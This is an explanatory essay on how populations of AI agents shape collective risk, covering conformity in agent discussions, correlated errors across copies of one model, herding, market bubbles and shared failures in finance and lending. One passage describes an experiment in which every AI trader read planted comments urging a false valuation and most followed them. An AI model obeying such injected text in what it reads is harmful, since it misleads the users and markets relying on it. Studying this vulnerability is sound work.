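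Human groups also become more accepting of such actions, apparently because they pay more attention to the consequences. Among AI models, the reasons seem to vary. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so brought the most benefit. Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with worse overall results, which greater attention to consequences can't explain. Keshmirian and colleagues examined how much the agents wrote about harm and how emotional or abstract their language was, but none of these explained the shift.

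### Compromise and premature agreement

Other tests have found little of the polarization that often occurs when like-minded people talk. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3 and had them discuss a question until they agreed. The average opinion started at 1.5, so polarization would have moved it towards 3. Across 24 versions of the experiment with three models, the mean shift was −0.09. In 21 of the 24, the final average was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents mostly compromised.

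Longer discussions did not make the agents more extreme. When Liu and colleagues prompted them to say what they really thought instead of settling in the middle, the agents talked two and a half times as much, but their final opinions stayed about the same. A prompt that made agents more receptive to new arguments raised the average by 0.19, too little to establish an effect.

Persuasive arguments theory may explain this, since copies of one model may all have thought of the same arguments and so have less to learn from each other. Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues assigned the agents their opinions as numbers, which the agents might give up more easily than opinions based on reasons.

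Agents do sometimes polarize, however. Zhu and colleagues cite simulations by Piao and colleagues in which agents discussing politics formed ties with like-minded agents, and their opinions moved further apart over time. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment couldn't choose whom to talk to.

A more consistent problem may be that agents agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared agents with 100 human groups that had tried to solve a logic puzzle. Participants had to work out which of four cards they needed to turn over to check a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The figure for the matching agent groups was 85% with a DeepSeek model in its ordinary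 chat mode and 96% when the model reasoned at length before answering.

Shao disguised the puzzle by replacing its familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%.

Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another. Full agreement then fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The chat agents seem to have agreed largely because they influenced each other, while most of the reasoning agents would have reached the same answer anyway. The reasoning agents' unanimity is therefore little more informative than one agent's opinion.

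Early agreement also limits what discussion can achieve. The reasoning groups took 2.3 rounds on average to reach a shared answer, and the chat groups took 4.4. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Tak and colleagues that groups of agents converged sooner than human groups. If an investment committee of agents settles this quickly, a member that has noticed an unusual danger or opportunity may not have time to persuade the others.

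How firmly agents keep their positions seems to depend partly on their instructions. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents detailed personalities and told them to stay in character. In Shao's experiment, telling agents to stick to a role also reduced agreement, though not to human levels. A company could therefore make the same group of agents more stubborn or more conformist by changing a few sentences in their prompts.

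### From other judgments to risk

Conformity works the same way whatever the agents are deciding, so Okawa's model could also describe a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. If each agent in a large group chose the sure sum 52.5% of the time when alone, and the agents conformed strongly enough, about 98% of them would end up choosing it. The group would look far more cautious than any of its members, although no agent's taste for risk had changed. By comparison, a majority vote among 11 agents that never communicated would choose the sure sum only about 57% of the time.

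The direction of a group's bias on other questions does not predict its attitude to risk. Groups based on different models settled on different words even when the individual agents behaved alike, so there is no reason to expect all models to shift the same way, whether towards risk or caution. Finding out how a group of agents will treat gambles requires testing that group on gambles, at the intended size and with the intended prompts.

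Agents can also compromise when they choose on a scale, but not when they have only two options. The risky and risk-averse agents in Okada and colleagues' experiment moved towards each other and stayed within their original range. If they had voted on whether to enter box 7, one would have had to give way completely. But groups can still shift in one direction on a scale, as the portfolios in Okawa's experiment and the moral ratings in Keshmirian and colleagues' did.

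The moral results apply to risk only indirectly. In the dilemmas, both outcomes are usually certain, so an agent that accepts one death to prevent five isn't gambling. The results would matter more for a decision like whether to release a drug that will help many people but might seriously harm a few. A group might approve the drug because discussion had made its members more willing to impose harm, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they had become more tolerant of risk. The agents' judgments didn't shift for less direct harms, which suggests that discussion might not affect ordinary financial gambles in the same way.

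Okawa's investment result is more closely related to risk, because a portfolio concentrated in one country is usually riskier than a varied one. Suppose American and foreign shares have the same expected return, each has a standard deviation of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A portfolio split evenly between them has a standard deviation of 17.3%. If a group of agents moves to 90% American shares, the standard deviation rises to 19.1%, with no increase in expected return. The group takes more risk, but a preference for familiar companies could explain this just as well as a taste for risk could.

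Conformity may have little effect on how groups handle small gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues found that leading models increasingly calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. If every agent already picks that option 99% of the time, talking to other copies can hardly make the group more consistent. A gap between the group's risk attitude and its members' seems more likely when the stakes are large or the odds are unclear, because the agents' answers then depend more on judgment. The experiments that bear most directly on risk used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Nano, which are well behind current models. Newer agents might conform less, or they might agree even more often because they reason in the same way.

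## Many separate decisions made by similar AI models

AI agents can affect a collective's risk without communicating. A company might sell the same financial agent to a million customers, or put the same driving software in every car it makes. Each copy decides for its own user, and nobody votes on the combined risk. That risk depends largely on whether the copies' results are independent.

### One choice for the user, thousands for the designer

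The philosopher Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf such an agent decides, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. She assumes the agent isn't morally responsible for its choices, so it must act as a proxy for some human. That could be the user, who would otherwise have faced the choice alone, or a designer or regulator, who decides how thousands of agents will choose.

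In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre would choose the second accident, where the team saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

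The odds are different for a designer who has to settle 100 such choices at once. If the cases are independent, always going to the first accident saves 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100. These are the same odds as in Samuelson's 100 coin tosses, because each gamble saves either two more people than the sure rescue or one fewer. Thoma argues that caution is unreasonable at this scale.

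Her other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing that person if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But across 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

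Designers usually build agents to maximize the expected value of some goal, which makes them risk neutral about that goal. Thoma's argument supports this practice if the agents are proxies for designers. If they are proxies for users, the agents should sometimes be cautious, or at least let users adjust how much risk the agents take. She also mentions the principle that designers who don't know a user's attitude to risk should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

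A gamble that is better on average can require a great many cases before it is almost certain to save more people. Thoma also considers a rescue team with only a 34% chance of saving three people, or slightly more than one person on average. Over 100 cases, this gamble would save fewer people than the safe choice about 46% of the time. The designer would need roughly 14,000 cases to bring that chance down to 5%.

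### Who receives the total

The strongest objection to making every agent risk neutral is that there may be no one who bears the combined outcome of the agents' decisions. Thoma contrasts her examples with traffic jams, where a common rule for all cars could leave every driver better off. In her examples, a common rule doesn't change the odds in any single case, so a cautious user has no reason to agree to it.

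An example with money illustrates the objection. Suppose 10,000 people each have a risk tolerance of $1,000, and each has a financial agent that can take either a sure $400 or an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Each person values the gamble at $380 and so would prefer the sure $400. If all the agents gamble, their users receive about $5 million in total instead of $4 million, with a negligible chance of receiving less than $4 million. But about half the users get nothing. No user receives the total, and the gamble was worth $20 less to each of them than the sure $400.

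If the users shared their winnings, each would get about $500 and would want the agents to gamble. A company that owns many independent projects is already in this position, as is a single user whose agent makes thousands of small trades. Thoma accepts that even individuals have reason to be risk neutral about choices they face very often.

The objection is weaker in the rescue example. People who might need rescuing are more likely to survive under the policy that saves more lives, so they have their own reason to care about the total. So it seems right for agents to be risk neutral when the same people share the results of many choices, and to follow the user's risk attitude when each user alone bears the results. Thoma points out that making agents risk neutral still has a drawback, because it gives designers or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

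In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán consider how to calibrate agents to their users' attitudes to risk, and what limits designers should put on that calibration. An agent that matched a reckless user could endanger other people, and there might be nobody to hold accountable. A designer could, for example, let users choose any level of caution when only their own savings are at stake, but set a minimum level when the agent drives a car. Thoma's argument about totals is instead a reason to limit caution.

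### When the copies share a mistake

Thoma's figures depend on the cases being independent, which they might not be if the same software estimates the odds in all of them. Suppose the rescue team's true chance of success at the second accident is equally likely to be 30% in every case or 70% in every case. The gamble still saves 150 people on average over 100 cases, but the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is about 39%, up from 0.04%. With 10,000 cases, the chance that it does worse than the safe choice is about 50%. A risk-neutral designer would still choose the gamble, but could no longer say that it was almost certain to save more lives.

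A formula shows how much averaging can help. Suppose each of N decisions has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two decisions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of the average when each agent's estimate of an asset's value has a typical error of $10.

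| Number of agents | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $4.36 | $7.42 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $3.30 | $7.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $3.16 | $7.07 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 agents is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this, because a single agent's typical error is $10 in every column.

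### Safer banks in a more fragile system

Economists have studied a similar problem in banking. Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed in 2011 that a bank can make itself safer by diversifying, but if all banks diversify in the same way, many of them are more likely to fail together. Wolf Wagner made a related argument in 2010.

Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of asset, and a bank fails if it loses more than a quarter of its money. Each year, each asset independently has a 9% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 60%. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

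If both banks instead put half their money in each asset, a 30% fall in one asset costs each bank only 15%, which it survives. The banks fail only if one asset loses 60% or both lose 30%, which happens about 2.8% of the time. Each bank is much less likely to fail than before, but the two now always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

Diversification can still be worthwhile, because the banks fail much less often overall. A regulator would prefer them to hold different assets only if a double failure did more than ten times as much harm as a single one. That might be true of a whole banking system, where surviving banks can take over the business of a failed one. Each bank's choice is cautious from its own point of view, but it can increase the risk of banks failing together, which most concerns everyone else.

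### AI traders with similar habits

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly different models trade. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its estimated value, the price's recent movements and volatility, and analysts' views. Because any sensible trader should tend to buy when the price is below the estimated value, the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that this gap could explain and compared what was left.

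The remaining trades of two models were more alike when the models were more capable, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading. Whether the same company had developed both models made no detectable difference. A single model's remaining trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between models' remaining trades. According to the formula, averaging seven models would reduce the variance to 0.0116, so adding more models would reduce it only slightly more.

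Some of this similarity may be harmless. The remaining trades include responses to analysts' views and recent price movements, and capable models might agree because they interpret this information correctly. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some randomness and makes the models look more alike than their individual trades would be. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 unrelated pairs would.

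Higher correlation doesn't necessarily make the average decision worse, because more capable models may also make smaller errors. Suppose, though, that a better model reduces the variance of each agent's error from 1 to 0.8 but raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5. A single agent is now more accurate, so each firm has good reason to choose the better model for itself. But the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ², which rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the average becomes less accurate whenever there are more than three agents.

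Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained copies of one AI model and some traders who bought and sold at random. As AI agents replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were AI agents, the price was off by 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model. Here, similar behaviour made the market more accurate because the agents had a good estimate of the asset's value and all traded on it.

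In another version, every agent also read eight comments in each round. Every comment claimed that the estimated value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. If the price is 100 when the true value rises to 120, an agent that trusts the estimate will buy, but one that believes the comments will think the asset is worth about 90 and sell. In markets with only AI agents, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as it was in markets with only random traders. The random traders did better because their mistakes partly cancelled out.

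Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three always did. But this is weak evidence that capability itself is dangerous, because the comments told the agents what to do, and human traders who believed them would have made the same mistake. The experiment also didn't include agents that read different comments, so it can't show how much of the harm came from agents reading the same ones.

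Using models from several developers offers limited protection against this problem. Suppose 20% of the variance in agents' errors comes from habits specific to their family of models, 30% from information that every agent shares and 50% from chance. The errors of two agents would then have a correlation of 0.5 if the agents came from the same family and 0.3 if they came from different families. Drawing agents from many families would therefore lower the minimum variance of their average error from 50% to 30% of a single agent's, but the shared information would prevent it from falling further.

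### Less herding among AI traders

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the market. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested for herding by repeating a 2009 experiment in which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino studied 32 finance professionals in London. The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

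In the first version, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. The four AI models did so 61% of the time on average, and the professionals 46%. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly, and traders sometimes do better by following the market instead. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time, and the professionals 51%. The models never herded in either version.

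This was partly a failure to use information. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. An agent using Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it decided to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. But the earlier traders had probably received good signals. Given their trades, the asset was worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way.

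A bank using AI agents would want them to notice such opportunities. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of their decisions in the second version, and their expected profit per trade rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. In simulations of 100 rounds of trading, these agents usually brought the price very close to the true value, with a final error of no more than 0.13 in at least three quarters of runs. In the worst run, the error was 99.99 because early traders had received wrong signals and the rest had followed them. AI agents may therefore herd more than they did in the main experiment once firms train them to maximize profit.

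### Why agents can agree without copying each other

Herding and correlation are different. A trader who herds responds to what other traders have done. Two traders can also make the same decision because they have the same information or interpret it in the same way, even if neither knows the other exists.

Hansen and Lee's experiment gave each agent a separate signal, so agents that trusted their own signals made largely independent mistakes. In a real market, an AI agent's "own" information is often its reading of public news. Suppose 100 traders each follow their own signal instead of herding, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, a majority of the traders will be wrong less than once in 10,000 trades. If all 100 signals come from the same model reading the same report, all the traders will be wrong 30% of the time.

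Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals, which were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When red meant good news and green meant bad, every decision by Claude 3.5 was wrong, because it sold on good news and bought on bad. A market full of such agents would have moved in the wrong direction without any of them copying another. Claude 3.7 did not have this problem, so newer models may avoid it, though they could share other mistakes.

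*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that markets of AI agents usually kept prices near the asset's true value, while human markets often produced bubbles. In the same experiments, the agents ended with more similar amounts of wealth than people did, which suggests that they used more similar strategies.

Agents may also respond differently to other people's trades than to their opinions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly ignored a history of trades, while those in Ross and colleagues' experiment followed written comments. If this difference is general, agents might be fairly resistant to a buying frenzy but vulnerable to a misleading report that they all read. Ren and colleagues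 note that nobody has yet tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

### Bubbles that most models would not create alone

Agents can also influence one another through prices. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 language models through a market experiment first designed for people. Six traders forecast an asset's price in each of 50 rounds, and they earn more when their forecasts are accurate. The price in each round is

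(average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so high forecasts largely make themselves come true.

When Saxena and colleagues gave all six traders the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Three others kept the price at or very near 60. The researchers then combined six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own. This mixed market produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs. Some runs stayed calm throughout, and in others a bubble appeared after 25 quiet rounds.

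A trader who knows the true value can still lose money by forecasting it. If five traders forecast 200 and the sixth forecasts the true value of 60, the price is about 171. Forecasts that miss by more than 7 earn nothing, so the sixth trader does better by joining the others. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when it traded with copies of itself. When Gemini traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that produces bubbles, it soon began to predict what they would do. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend in such markets, but more cautiously, and it made the markets calmer.

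This group clearly behaved in a way that most of its members would not among copies of themselves. It is less clear that its risk attitude changed, because the traders were forecasting prices and never chose how much risk to bear. The experiment also complicates the case for mixing models. A mixture prevented a bubble in about half the runs, but it could also create one in a market that would have been stable with only Gemini 3 Flash traders.

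### Failures that a larger population can't dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of what happens when many agents depend on the same underlying model. One result is that a shared fault sets a minimum level of extreme loss, however many agents there are. The paper is compatible with the herding experiments, which Lee also co-authored, because it concerns faults that agents share.

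Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, about ten agents fail in an average year, and in the worst 1% of years the average is about 19. Now suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a fault in the shared model, which has a 0.5% chance each year of making all of them fail at once. The average is still about ten failures a year, but in the worst 1% of years an average of about half the agents fail. With 10,000 agents, the average share failing in the worst 1% of years would drop from about 1.9% to 1.3% if failures were independent, but would stay at about half if the agents shared the fault.

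Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this minimum, and that regulators would have to limit dependence on any single model before a failure occurs. Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm, since monitoring might still limit a loss that unfolds slowly. Their numbers are illustrative, so the theory doesn't show how large the risk is today. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that the number of developers would be a poor measure of dependence. They recommend measuring how similarly a population of models behaves, in addition to testing each model alone.

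### When every lender gives the same answer

Similar models can also make a system too cautious. Suppose 20 lenders each have a 10% chance of approving a loan to an unusual but sound business. If they decide independently, the business has an 88% chance of finding at least one willing lender. If all 20 use the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance falls to 10%.

The average number of approvals is two in both cases, and no lender has become more cautious. But sharing a model makes a polyarchy of independent lenders act like a single reviewer. If the business were unsound, sharing a model would be an improvement.

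Sharing a model also makes lending less stable. Independent lenders would usually approve between zero and four such loans, while lenders sharing a model would approve either none or all 20. If the developer released a slightly more risk-tolerant version, every lender could switch on the same day from refusing these businesses to approving them.
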